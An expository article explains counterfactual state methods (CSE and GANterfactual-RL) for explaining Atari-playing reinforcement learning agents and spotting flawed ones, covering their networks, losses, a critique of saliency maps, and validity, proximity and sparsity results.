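# Counterfactual state explanations for spotting faulty reinforcement learning agents

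## What a counterfactual state is, and why a flawed agent can look normal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more of them. A counterfactual state helps explain what an agent does by showing a situation it faced, changed just enough that it would have acted differently. If the agent works from images, the counterfactual state is also an image, so a person can compare it with the original. Researchers hope that people with no training in machine learning can use such pairs to find out what an agent takes into account and what it misses.

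Ordinary testing can fail to reveal an agent's flaw. For *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) built two agents that played the Atari game Space Invaders with nearly equal average scores. One of them could not see its own ship, yet people could not reliably identify it by watching the two play. The researchers had acceptance testing in mind, where someone who did not build the agent must decide whether to use it. They imagine this person pausing a replay at an important moment and asking for counterfactual states that help show whether the agent has picked up on the relevant parts of the screen.

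The score is a poor guide because it only adds up results. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, a paper on debugging agents, point out that cumulative reward does not reveal the logic behind individual actions. An experiment by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, shows how poorly the score can reflect that logic. They trained an agent on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The running score appears on the screen, but a sensible player wouldn't use it to decide where to go. When the researchers changed only the displayed score, for example by resetting it or replacing it with random values, the agent played worse, typically because it died early. In normal play this dependence would presumably stay hidden, since the game is deterministic and the score climbs in much the same way each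 time.

### Agents, policies and latent representations

The standard mathematical description of the agent's task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At every time step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high total reward. The reward specifies the agent's goals only indirectly, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) note in *GANterfactual-RL*, so the trained agent's strategy may surprise people even when it is optimal for that reward.

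For agents that play from images, the policy is a deep neural network. The Space Invaders agent of Olson and colleagues takes in four successive monochrome frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers. The network's earlier layers, $A$, compress this state $s$ into a latent representation, $z = A(s)$, which is a list of 256 numbers. The last layer turns $z$ into an action distribution, $\pi(z)$, which assigns a probability to each available action. Information about the screen that is not in $z$ cannot affect what the agent does, so methods for explaining the agent often start from $z$.

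Drawing a new game image requires other networks. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short latent representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. After training, one can change the latent numbers slightly and decode them to produce an image that never occurred in the data. However, the latent space of a plain autoencoder has "holes", regions that correspond to no real image, and decoding a point from one of them produces something that looks wrong.

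A generative adversarial network, or GAN, optimizes for realism more directly. Its generator draws images, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator in turn learns to draw images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is used. Researchers can also train a discriminator to detect something else, such as information about the agent's action, while another network learns to hide it.

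The main test beds are Atari 2600 games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a common benchmark. In Space Invaders, the agent moves a ship beneath three barriers and exchanges fire with approaching aliens. In Ms. Pac-Man, it steers through a maze, eating pills and dealing with ghosts. The rules are simple enough that a newcomer can judge whether a move makes sense, but the agent still has to work from pixels.

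### The definition, with two examples

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, and somebody asks why it did not take $a'$. The original state $s$ is the query state and $a'$ the counterfactual action. A counterfactual state $s'$ is then a minimal change of $s$ for which the policy chooses $a'$ instead of $a$. With some measure $d$ of how far apart two states are, and writing $\pi(\tilde{s})$ for the action that the agent chooses in a candidate state $\tilde{s}$, this becomes

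$$s' = \arg\min_{\tilde{s}} \; d(s, \tilde{s}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(\tilde{s}) = a'.$$

For an agent with an action distribution, the chosen action is the most probable one.

In a Space Invaders example from Olson and colleagues, the agent moves left and shoots. Their counterfactual state is nearly the same screen with one alien removed, and in it the agent moves right. A viewer can infer that this alien influenced the original choice. The inference covers only that one decision, and the researchers leave the long-term effects of following a policy to future work.

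The Pac-Man example from Huber and colleagues is more useful for diagnosis because it separates two explanations for the same behaviour. Pac-Man does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner when a ghost is nearby. The agent may be avoiding the ghost, or it may never have learned to recognise the shortest path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent heads straight for the pill. So the agent can find the path, and it probably took the detour because of the ghost.

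A good counterfactual state must change the agent's action to the intended one. It must also stay close to the query state, so that the viewer can tell which differences mattered, and look like something the game could show.

The first two demands are not enough without the last. Neural networks are open to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that still alter the network's output. An adversarial version of a Space Invaders screen could satisfy the formula above, with a tiny $d$ and the right action, but the viewer would see two pictures that look identical. Olson and colleagues also warn that the agent can assign a high probability to the counterfactual action $a'$ on an image that any person would recognise as fake.

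"Minimal" also depends on what counts as a change. This is easy to settle in small worlds that a few variables describe completely. Elashkin and Grumberg use a simulated taxi whose state consists of its two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. They measure the distance between two states by adding up the differences in the coordinates, plus one for every other variable that differs. Then they search outward from the query state until the action changes, which finds the nearest counterfactual states exactly. They accept any change of action, while the formula above requires a particular one. When the taxi is at the passenger's location, a well-trained agent picks the passenger up. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step makes the agent drive instead. Changing the destination rightly has no effect on the pickup.

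Even here, a person has to choose the variables, and a different choice can give different distances. Measuring distance is much harder with pixels. In the Atari game Crazy Climber, the climber stays at a fixed height on the screen while the building scrolls down behind him, so a single step up, though trivial in the game, changes pixels across the whole tower. Removing an enemy matters far more but changes far fewer pixels. Any method for image-based agents therefore needs a better measure of closeness than counting changed pixels, and much of the technical work in this field aims to provide one.

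### Where the idea came from

The idea began with ordinary classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. According to Huber and colleagues, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced counterfactual explanations to explainable AI, framing them as an optimisation problem. The paper deals with automated decisions about people and with European data protection law. It discusses explanations as a way to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. For instance, a rejected loan applicant may care less about how the model works than about what income would have been enough for approval.

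Support also came from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that most authors in the area consider why-questions contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is what the person expected. A companion paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), cites the philosopher Lipton for a practical advantage of contrastive questions, which is that answering one only requires understanding the difference between the two cases, not the event's other causes.

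Counterfactual states fit this scheme well. The action $a'$ is the foil, and the difference between $s$ and $s'$ is the answer. Some authors in Miller's survey, however, deny that every why-question has a hidden foil, and hold that people ask contrastive questions mainly when something unexpected happens. A flawed agent that looks normal does nothing unexpected, so the person inspecting it has no surprise to prompt a question. A person or an automatic rule has to choose which moments to explain and which foils to use, and how much the explanation reveals may depend on that choice.

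*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to agents that play from images and introduced the term "counterfactual state". Its first example was again from Space Invaders, with an agent that moves right in the original screen and shoots in the altered one. Adapting the methods used for classifiers was not straightforward. Many of their generators learn from the labelled data the classifier was trained on, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such dataset, so researchers have to record the agent playing. Its actions are also parts of a longer strategy. Huber and colleagues add that rewards may arrive long after the action that led to them, so the reason for a move may not be visible on the screen at that moment.

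### How it differs from a saliency map

The more common way to explain a single action from an image is a saliency map, a heat map that marks the regions with the most influence on the agent's output. One way to compute it is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole image. In the Pac-Man example, the map might highlight the ghost. The viewer would learn that the ghost matters in some way, but not what would have to change for Pac-Man to turn towards the pill. The ghost might have to disappear, move a little further away, or turn blue, which makes it edible.

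People tend to fill this gap with a story, and Atrey and colleagues checked how well evidence supports such stories. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then ran their own tests on versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them alter the game's internal state and have the game redraw the screen.

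The most famous story comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and agents are said to learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. The saliency map showed a bright patch at the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the patch should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it did not do so consistently. In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to light up more than distant ones, yet moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. The tampered score counter from earlier is perhaps the most damaging case. The agent's play got worse to different degrees under the different manipulations, but the counter's saliency stayed much the same, so a person who relied on the maps would have missed the change.

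These tests cover two games and agents trained with a single algorithm. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but should not be treated as explanations on their own. Olson and colleagues, who had already proposed counterfactual states, cite the result in their 2021 paper as evidence that saliency maps alone can lead people to wrong inferences. They also cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some saliency techniques gave the same results even after the model's parameters or the data labels were randomized.

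Counterfactual states may not escape the problem. Atrey and colleagues chose each change themselves to test a definite hypothesis, and the game rendered the result. With a counterfactual state from a generative network, the user names an action and the method finds the change. This is convenient for someone who has no hypothesis yet, but the network generates the image and can depict the game incorrectly. The viewer also still has to infer a claim such as "it avoids ghosts" from a few altered pixels, which is the kind of inference that went wrong with the tunnel.

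Few researchers have taken up the approach so far. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. Of these, 54 explain an agent's action through the features of the state it was in, most often with saliency maps, and only five of those use counterfactual states. Three of the five use GANs, including the methods of Olson and colleagues (2021) and Huber and colleagues. Another makes changes that its designers fixed in advance, and the last searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state. The count depends somewhat on how methods are classified, since Saulières puts those that return whole counterfactual sequences in a separate category.

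Newer work has added to the five but changed little overall. One addition is Elashkin and Grumberg's exact search. Another is the model described in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which works backwards from the current state to an earlier one in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) still describe counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. They try to go further with a simulated bike-sharing scheme that has five stations.

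## Generating the image by separating the scene from the action

Searching for a counterfactual state directly among pixels tends to fail. In 2019, Olson and colleagues tried it with the Contrastive Explanation Method, an image classification technique that looks for missing features whose presence would change the result. Even after an extensive search for good settings, the technique returned images that were either identical to the query state or full of "snow". Their own method, Counterfactual State Explanations (CSE), compresses a screen into two separate descriptions, one of the scene and one of what the agent is inclined to do in it. It then changes the second description and draws a new screen from both, rather than editing pixels.

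The separation comes from photo editing. In *Fader Networks*, Lample and colleagues (2017) trained a network to compress a portrait into a code that leaves out one attribute, such as whether the person wears glasses. A second network redraws the portrait from the code and the attribute, so a user can add glasses to the same face. CSE uses the agent's action distribution as the attribute. The analogy is imperfect because glasses occupy a known part of the picture, while an action distribution is the agent's response to the whole screen. Nobody can tell in advance which pixels should change with the distribution, so the networks have to learn that from examples.

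### The networks and their losses

CSE starts with a fixed, trained agent, divided as before into its earlier layers, $A$, and its last layer, $\pi$. Olson and colleagues then train an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ to use with this agent.

The training data come from the agent's own play. For the 2021 version of the method, the agent played for 25 million steps and made a random move in 20% of them, which took it into situations it would otherwise seldom reach. The researchers pair each screen with the action distribution the network computed for it, whatever move followed, so the random moves do not corrupt the data. Huber and colleagues still see problems with training on raw play, because successive screens are nearly alike, the same situations recur from game to game, and actions the agent seldom uses supply few examples.

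The encoder compresses the screen into just 16 numbers, $E(s)$. The generator receives these numbers together with the action distribution and redraws the screen. For $N$ recorded states, the reconstruction loss is

$$L_{AE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert_2^2 ,$$

the average squared difference between the redrawn screen and the original. It forces $E$ to retain, and $G$ to use, whatever helps in redrawing the screen.

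With this loss alone, $G$ would learn to generate the image from $E(s)$ without using the action distribution. The agent computes that distribution from the screen, so if $E(s)$ describes the screen well enough, it already contains everything the distribution could add. Changing the distribution afterwards would then not change the image.

The discriminator is there to prevent this. It receives only $E(s)$ and predicts the agent's full action distribution from it, with the loss

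$$L_{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 .$$

If $D$ predicts well, the 16 numbers still contain information about what the agent will do. The encoder therefore trains against $D$, with the adversarial loss

$$L_{Adv} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{s} -H(D(E(s))), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

$H$ is the entropy of the discriminator's prediction. It is zero when $D$ puts all the probability on one action and largest when $D$ spreads the probability evenly, at about 1.79 for the six actions of Space Invaders. Minimising $L_{Adv}$ pushes $E$ towards codes for which $D$'s prediction is close to uniform. Making $D$ wrong would not be enough, because if $D$ reliably predicted "left" whenever the agent was about to go right, one could still recover the action by reversing the prediction.

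During training, $D$ minimises $L_D$, $G$ minimises $L_{AE}$, and $E$ minimises both $L_{AE}$ and $L_{Adv}$. Olson and colleagues call the resulting code action-invariant. It lacks the information relevant to the agent's choice, so $G$ must get that information from the action distribution to redraw the screen accurately. A different distribution should then produce a different picture of the same scene.

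The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training removes action-related information from $E(s)$. If $\lambda$ is small, $E(s)$ keeps much of that information, so changing the action distribution hardly changes the image. A very large $\lambda$ removes so much information that $G$ draws unrealistic screens. Olson and colleagues used 20 in 2019 and 50 in the 2021 version, except for the flawed Space Invaders agent, where they used 100. A higher $\lambda$ by itself makes the image depend more on the action distribution, so some of the difference between the two Space Invaders agents' counterfactual states could come from this setting.

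Under these losses, $D$ can use anything on the screen that correlates with an action, whether or not it affects the agent's choice. Suppose an agent mostly moves right late in the game, when few aliens are left. The number of aliens would then help $D$ predict the move even if it had no effect on the agent's choice. $E$ would tend to drop the number from its code, $G$ would tend to infer it from the action distribution, and a counterfactual state for "move right" might show fewer aliens for that reason alone. $G$ learns how screens usually look when the agent has a given action distribution, which can differ from what caused that distribution.

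### Finding an action distribution the agent might produce

Olson and colleagues argue that the trained $G$ could produce unrealistic images if it were simply given $E(s)$ and a distribution in which the counterfactual action $a'$ has probability 1 and every other action 0. $G$ was trained only on distributions that the agent produced in play, and the agent may never have been that certain of $a'$. In Space Invaders, for instance, an agent about to move right might also give a fair probability to moving right while shooting.

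They look instead for a distribution that the agent would produce from an internal state close to its present one. This means searching through values of $z$, where the search could end in one of the "holes" of an ordinary latent space. To avoid this, Olson and colleagues train a Wasserstein autoencoder on the agent's latent representations. Its encoder $E_W$ turns $z$ into a code $z_w$ of 128 numbers, and its decoder $D_W$ turns the code back into $z$. The loss is

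$$L_{WAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \lVert D_W(E_W(z)) - z \rVert_2^2 + \text{MMD} .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much the distributions of two sets of points differ. Wasserstein autoencoders generally use it to compare the codes with points from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, which keeps the codes in one region with few gaps. Olson and colleagues also chose this type of autoencoder because it tends to keep nearby points close together in the new space. They need this property because they use distance in that space to measure how small a change is.

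The search follows *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, by Neal, Olson and colleagues. That paper takes its definition of a counterfactual from the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" means roughly that kangaroos topple over in any state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as possible. If a list of numbers can represent a state of affairs and a distance can represent resemblance, finding the relevant state becomes a numerical optimisation. Neal and colleagues use it to ask, for example, what a picture of some other digit would look like if it were a 3.

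For CSE, the corresponding problem is to find the code $z_w^*$ that is closest to the query state's code, $E_W(A(s))$, among those for which $a'$ is the agent's most probable action. Hard conditions like this one are awkward for gradient descent, a procedure that improves a solution in many small steps. Olson and colleagues replace the condition with a second term in the quantity to be minimised:

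$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \; \lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr),$$

where $\pi(z, a')$ is the probability of $a'$ given $z$. The first term penalises distance from the query state. The second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. If the probability of $a'$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, the second term drops by about 0.59, so the move pays off if it costs less than that in squared distance. Going from 0.1 all the way to 0.9 is worth about 2.2.

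The relaxed formula doesn't guarantee the condition it replaced, so someone has to check whether the search met it. The agent's last layer computes a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the slope of the second term with respect to the raw score of $a'$ is exactly $-\pi(z, a')$. The pull towards $a'$ is therefore weakest when $a'$ is improbable, which is when the search has furthest to go. If $a'$ has a probability of 0.001, there is almost no pull at the start, and the search can settle close to the query state without ever making $a'$ the agent's first choice. The more common loss $-\log \pi(z, a')$ instead pulls hardest when $a'$ is improbable.

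The search can also be slow. Huber and colleagues measured an average of about 6.2 seconds per image for the normal Space Invaders agent, with a standard deviation of 9.7 seconds, but only 0.02 seconds for the flawed one. Some frames may need far more steps than others, which would explain the wide spread.

### One Space Invaders frame from start to finish

In the earlier example, the agent moves left and shoots, and someone asks why it did not move right. The agent's last layer computes six probabilities from the 256 numbers of $z$, and "move left and shoot" has the highest.

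CSE's encoder $E$ compresses the frame into 16 numbers, which should describe whatever does not affect the agent's choice and stay fixed from here on. Separately, $E_W$ turns the frame's $z$ into the 128 numbers of $z_w$. Gradient descent then changes $z_w$ step by step to make "move right" more probable while keeping $z_w$ close to its starting value.

When the search stops at $z_w^*$, the decoder $D_W$ turns it back into 256 numbers. These stand for an internal state that the agent is not in but might plausibly be in. The agent's own last layer converts them into six new probabilities, ideally with "move right" at the top. $G$ then combines the new probabilities with the 16 fixed numbers to draw the counterfactual state:

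$$s' = G\bigl(E(s), \pi(D_W(z_w^*))\bigr).$$

In the published example, the new screen has one alien fewer.

$G$ produces the entire screen from 22 numbers, 16 for the scene and six for the action. Everything else about how Space Invaders looks has to come from what $G$ learned in training. $G$ also redraws the parts of the picture that should stay the same, so the counterfactual state can differ from the original in places that have nothing to do with the action.

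The search adjusts 128 numbers, but $G$ receives only the six action probabilities. If two different internal states gave the same action distribution, perhaps because the agent would move right to dodge a shot in one and to line up its own in the other, $G$ would generate the same image for both. One variant in the 2021 paper by Olson and colleagues also gives $G$ the Wasserstein code. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the separation and train a single latent space that encodes both the agent's observations and the outcomes of its behaviour. They produce counterfactuals by moving through that space, either along a gradient or towards other cases from a pool.

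Olson and colleagues give the length of $z$ as 256, but Huber and colleagues, who reused their code, give 32 for the Space Invaders agents and 256 for their own Pac-Man agents. If 32 is right and the Wasserstein autoencoder still encoded $z$ as 128 numbers, it would have expanded the agent's representation, although Olson and colleagues describe the new space as lower-dimensional. The procedure would work the same way, but the expansion would weaken the argument that the new space has fewer holes because it is more compact.

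### Which parts matter

In 2019, Olson and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes or replaces part of a system to find out what that part contributes. They removed the encoder, the discriminator and the Wasserstein autoencoder all at once. This left a generator that learned to redraw the screen directly from $z$, and a search that changed $z$ to make $a'$ more probable. Thirty participants rated the realism of screens from 1 to 6, and gave this version an average of 1.93, compared with 4.00 for the full method and 4.97 for real game screens.

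Together, the additional networks help a great deal, but removing them all at once doesn't show which one is responsible. Olson and colleagues ran ten ablations for the 2021 paper. In the most informative one, they skipped the search and edited the action distribution by hand before passing it to the generator, which produced images of similar quality.

This result weakens the case for the Wasserstein autoencoder, which was meant to keep unrealistic action distributions from reaching the generator. The way the parts connect makes the result less surprising. The simple version from 2019 generated its images directly from $z$, so any strange $z$ the search found could spoil the picture. In the full method, $z$ is not an input to the generator. A strange internal state can spoil the picture only by producing a strange set of six probabilities, and the generator apparently works well even with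 hand-made ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that most of the gain in realism comes from using the encoder and discriminator to separate the scene from the action. The evidence is indirect, though, and pictures of similar quality may not explain the agent equally well.

The autoencoder may still be useful for something other than realism. It provides a distance between the agent's actual state and the one in which it would act differently, which editing the probabilities by hand does not. In their first study, Olson and colleagues used this distance to decide which action to ask about. For each chosen frame, they picked the action that required the largest change in the Wasserstein code, excluding doing nothing.

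### The missing check on the finished image

By definition, the agent must choose $a'$ in a counterfactual state. CSE applies this requirement to the wrong object. The search looks for an internal state, $D_W(z_w^*)$, that leads to $a'$, and then $G$ draws a screen. If the agent looked at that screen, its layers $A$ would compute a new internal state, $A(s')$, and no part of the method makes this resemble the one the search found. A loss that tied the two ends together would need a term such as

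$$\lVert \pi(A(G(E(s), p))) - p \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the action distribution that $G$ received. This would penalise $G$ whenever the agent's response to the picture differed from the response the picture was supposed to produce. None of the losses in CSE contains anything like it.

During training, $G$ always receives a scene code $E(s)$ and an action distribution from the same screen, and it learns to restore that screen. To draw a counterfactual state, it has to combine the scene code of one screen with the action distribution of another. The method relies on $G$ to handle this mismatch sensibly because $E(s)$ is supposed to contain no information about the action. If some of that information remains, the two inputs conflict, and $G$ may follow the scene code and draw something close to the original screen.

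Huber and colleagues' main technical objection to CSE is that the agent's action is used only in the losses for latent representations, so the generator learns to change the action only indirectly. Olson and colleagues had acknowledged this themselves. In Huber and colleagues' tests, most of the final images did not lead the agent to choose the intended action.

The method that inspired the search did not have this gap. Neal and colleagues wanted images that belong to none of the categories a classifier knows, to use as training data for recognising unfamiliar objects. At every step of their search, they generate the image, run the classifier on it, and use the result to determine the next step. CSE could in principle do something similar, since it already has access to the agent's whole network.

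Such a check calls for caution, because a search that optimises an image for the agent's response can produce an adversarial example. Neal and colleagues expect to avoid this by searching the codes of a generator that has learned to draw realistic images, rather than searching pixels. Olson and colleagues consider the agent's response to the finished image a misleading measure of quality. That is a good reason not to trust an image merely because the agent responds to it as intended. But it does little to excuse an image to which the agent responds differently, because such an image is not a counterfactual state by their own definition.

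A single generated image is hard to test on the agent because it doesn't show motion, whereas the agent normally receives four successive frames, from which it can tell where things are heading. To test the images from their own method, Huber and colleagues stack the same frame four times, so the agent receives a game in which nothing moves. An image could then fail the test because the generator drew it badly or because the agent reacts differently to a motionless scene.

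Huber and colleagues also object that CSE requires extensive access to the agent's inner workings. The user must be able to read out $z$, feed internal states that never occurred into the last layer, and compute gradients through that layer. In acceptance testing, the tester may lack this access and have only a program that takes in screens and returns actions. Even with full access, the encoder, the generator and the Wasserstein autoencoder must be trained again for each agent, because they all learn from the internal states or action distributions of one particular network.

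## Generating the image by translating between actions

Image translation networks can turn a photograph of horses into one of zebras while leaving the meadow as it was. They can learn this from two piles of photographs, one for each animal, without ever seeing the same scene both ways. Huber and colleagues noticed that an agent sorts its game screens into piles of this kind. The screens on which it moves left form one group, those on which it moves right another, and so on for every action $a_i$:

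$$A_i = \{ s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \}.$$

To explain why the agent did not go right, GANterfactual-RL trains a single generator to translate a screen where the agent goes left into one where it would go right. One pass through the generator replaces CSE's search through internal states. Training also includes a check on the finished image, which CSE lacks, but this check uses an imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself.

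The analogy with horses is imperfect because zebras differ from horses in much the same way in every photograph, while Pac-Man may go left to escape a ghost on one screen and to eat a pill on the next. The generator therefore has to learn which change suits each screen. It also returns only one image for each screen and target action, even if several changes would have the same effect on the agent.

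### One generator and three losses

Five actions allow 20 translations from one action to another, and six allow 30. Huber and colleagues therefore use StarGAN, which Choi and colleagues designed to translate between many groups with one generator. The generator $G$ takes a screen $s$ and a target action $a'$ and generates a new screen, $G(s, a')$. The discriminator outputs $D_{src}$, which scores how real a screen looks, and $D_{cls}$, which estimates the probability of each action the agent might take on it.

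The adversarial loss is responsible for realism:

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{s}[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\bigl[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{s}} D_{src}(\hat{s}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\bigr].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The discriminator learns to make $L_{adv}$ large by scoring real screens above generated ones, and the generator learns to make it small by producing screens that score highly. The last term, weighted by $\lambda_{gp} = 10$, keeps the slope of the score close to 1 at points $\hat{s}$ between real and generated images. If the score jumped abruptly from generated to real images, the generator would get little guidance on how to improve.

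The classification loss brings in the action and has two parts:

$$L_{cls}^{a} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)], \qquad L_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))].$$

The discriminator minimises the first part on recorded screens, so it learns to predict what the agent does. The generator minimises the second part, so it learns to draw screens for which the discriminator predicts $a'$.

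A generator could satisfy both losses by ignoring the query state and always returning the same realistic screen for "right". The reconstruction loss discourages this by translating the new screen back to the original action $a$ and comparing the result with the original screen:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1\bigr].$$

A stock picture contains no clue to where the ghosts and pills were, so the generator could not find its way back from it.

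Huber and colleagues say this loss makes the network change only what matters to the agent's choice, but strictly it requires the change to be reversible, not small. None of the losses includes the distance between $s$ and $s'$, which the definition of a counterfactual state minimises. The loss does not penalise a large change if the generator can undo it. It does penalise removing a ghost completely, because the new screen no longer shows where to put the ghost back. The loss therefore favours leaving a faint trace of the ghost.

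The two networks minimise

$$L_D = -L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls} L_{cls}^{a}, \qquad L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls} L_{cls}^{a'} + \lambda_{rec} L_{rec},$$

with $\lambda_{cls} = 1$ and $\lambda_{rec} = 10$. The terms have different units, so the 10 doesn't mean that reconstruction counts ten times as much. Huber and colleagues kept these weights from StarGAN, whose authors had tuned them on photographs of celebrities' faces. They did drop one of its habits, which was to mirror some training images. A mirrored face is still a face, but a mirrored game screen may be impossible, or may call for a different action.

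The only information these formulas use about the agent is the action recorded for each screen. They don't use its internal state or a gradient through its network, so an acceptance tester without access to the network could still train the generator. Huber and colleagues applied the method unchanged to agents trained with three different learning algorithms. Each agent still needs its own generator and a large amount of recorded play.

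### Preparing the recordings

Huber and colleagues tested the method on the two Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues and on three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The blue-ghost agent learned from the game's normal score, in which edible blue ghosts are worth the most. The power-pill agent earned rewards only for power pills, and the fear-ghost agent earned a point for every step it survived.

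For each agent they recorded 400,000 screens, with a random move in 20% of steps, as for CSE. They discarded the screens with random moves because the policy did not choose those actions. For the Pac-Man agents they then removed duplicate screens and some of the screens with common actions, until no action dominated. This left 230,450 screens for the blue-ghost agent and 277,045 for the power-pill agent, but only 40,580 for the fear-ghost agent. For Space Invaders they skipped these two steps to stay closer to the conditions of Olson and colleagues, and instead removed only the training screens that also occurred in the test set.

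To measure what the preparation contributes, they trained a second generator for the blue-ghost agent without it. The share of images that produced the intended action fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and the share of unchanged colour values fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The experiment covers one agent and removes all the preparation steps at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Both generators were also tested on the cleaned, balanced test set, which favours the one trained on similar data. Even without the preparation, GANterfactual-RL stayed well above CSE, which reached 0.28 for the same agent, so better data can explain only part of the difference between the methods.

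### Measuring the images

Huber and colleagues use three measures of quality, each from 0 to 1, with higher values better. Validity is the share of generated images that make the agent take the target action. If $N_T$ of $N$ images succeed,

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}.$$

Proximity measures how much the colours changed in total, and sparsity how many colour values stayed exactly the same:

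$$\text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - G(s,a') \rVert_1}{255 \cdot S}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - G(s,a') \rVert_0}{S}.$$

$S$ is the number of colour values in the image, three per pixel, and each value runs from 0 to 255. The first norm sums the sizes of the changes, and the second counts the values that changed. The table gives averages for both methods and the time to generate one image after training.

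| Agent | Method | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue-ghost | GANterfactual-RL | 0.59 | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.28 | 0.992 | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Pac-Man, power-pill | GANterfactual-RL | 0.49 | 0.997 | 0.70 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.32 | 0.566 |
| Pac-Man, fear-ghost | GANterfactual-RL | 0.46 | 0.995 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| | CSE | 0.20 | 0.992 | 0.32 | 0.020 |
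| Space Invaders, normal | GANterfactual-RL | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.18 | 0.995 | 0.89 | 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | GANterfactual-RL | 0.53 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.011 |
| | CSE | 0.17 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL outperforms CSE in every comparison, and its lead matters most on validity. An agent that responded to the images at random would take the target action with a probability of about 0.20 in Pac-Man and 0.17 in Space Invaders. CSE's validity is close to these values for every agent except the blue-ghost one. Real agents don't respond at random, so this baseline is rough, but it suggests that CSE's images had little control over which action the agent took.

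GANterfactual-RL does much better but still fails in 30% to 54% of cases. A viewer cannot recognise a failed image by sight. A tester who can run the agent could feed each image to it and discard the failures, but this would leave some questions unanswered. The fear-ghost agent has the lowest validity and by far the lowest sparsity of the five, perhaps because its generator was trained on the fewest screens.

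Proximity hardly separates the methods because it averages change over the whole image. In an image of 176 by 176 pixels, or 30,976 in all, changing a 100-pixel object by half the colour range produces a total change of 100 × 0.5 / 30,976, or about 0.0016 of the maximum, so proximity is about 0.998. Shifting every colour value by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives a lower proximity of 0.996. The measure can therefore rate an image with a missing enemy as closer to the original than one with an imperceptible tint. Proximity is a little more informative when read as a distance from 1. For the blue-ghost agent, CSE's 0.992 means more than twice as much total change as GANterfactual-RL's 0.997.

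Sparsity has the opposite weakness, because a change of one step counts as much as a change from black to white. The tinted image would score 0. For the blue-ghost agent, GANterfactual-RL altered 27% of the colour values and CSE 67%, but with both methods the altered values changed by an average of only about 3 steps out of 255. Most of these differences are probably slight errors in redrawing the maze, with a few real changes among them.

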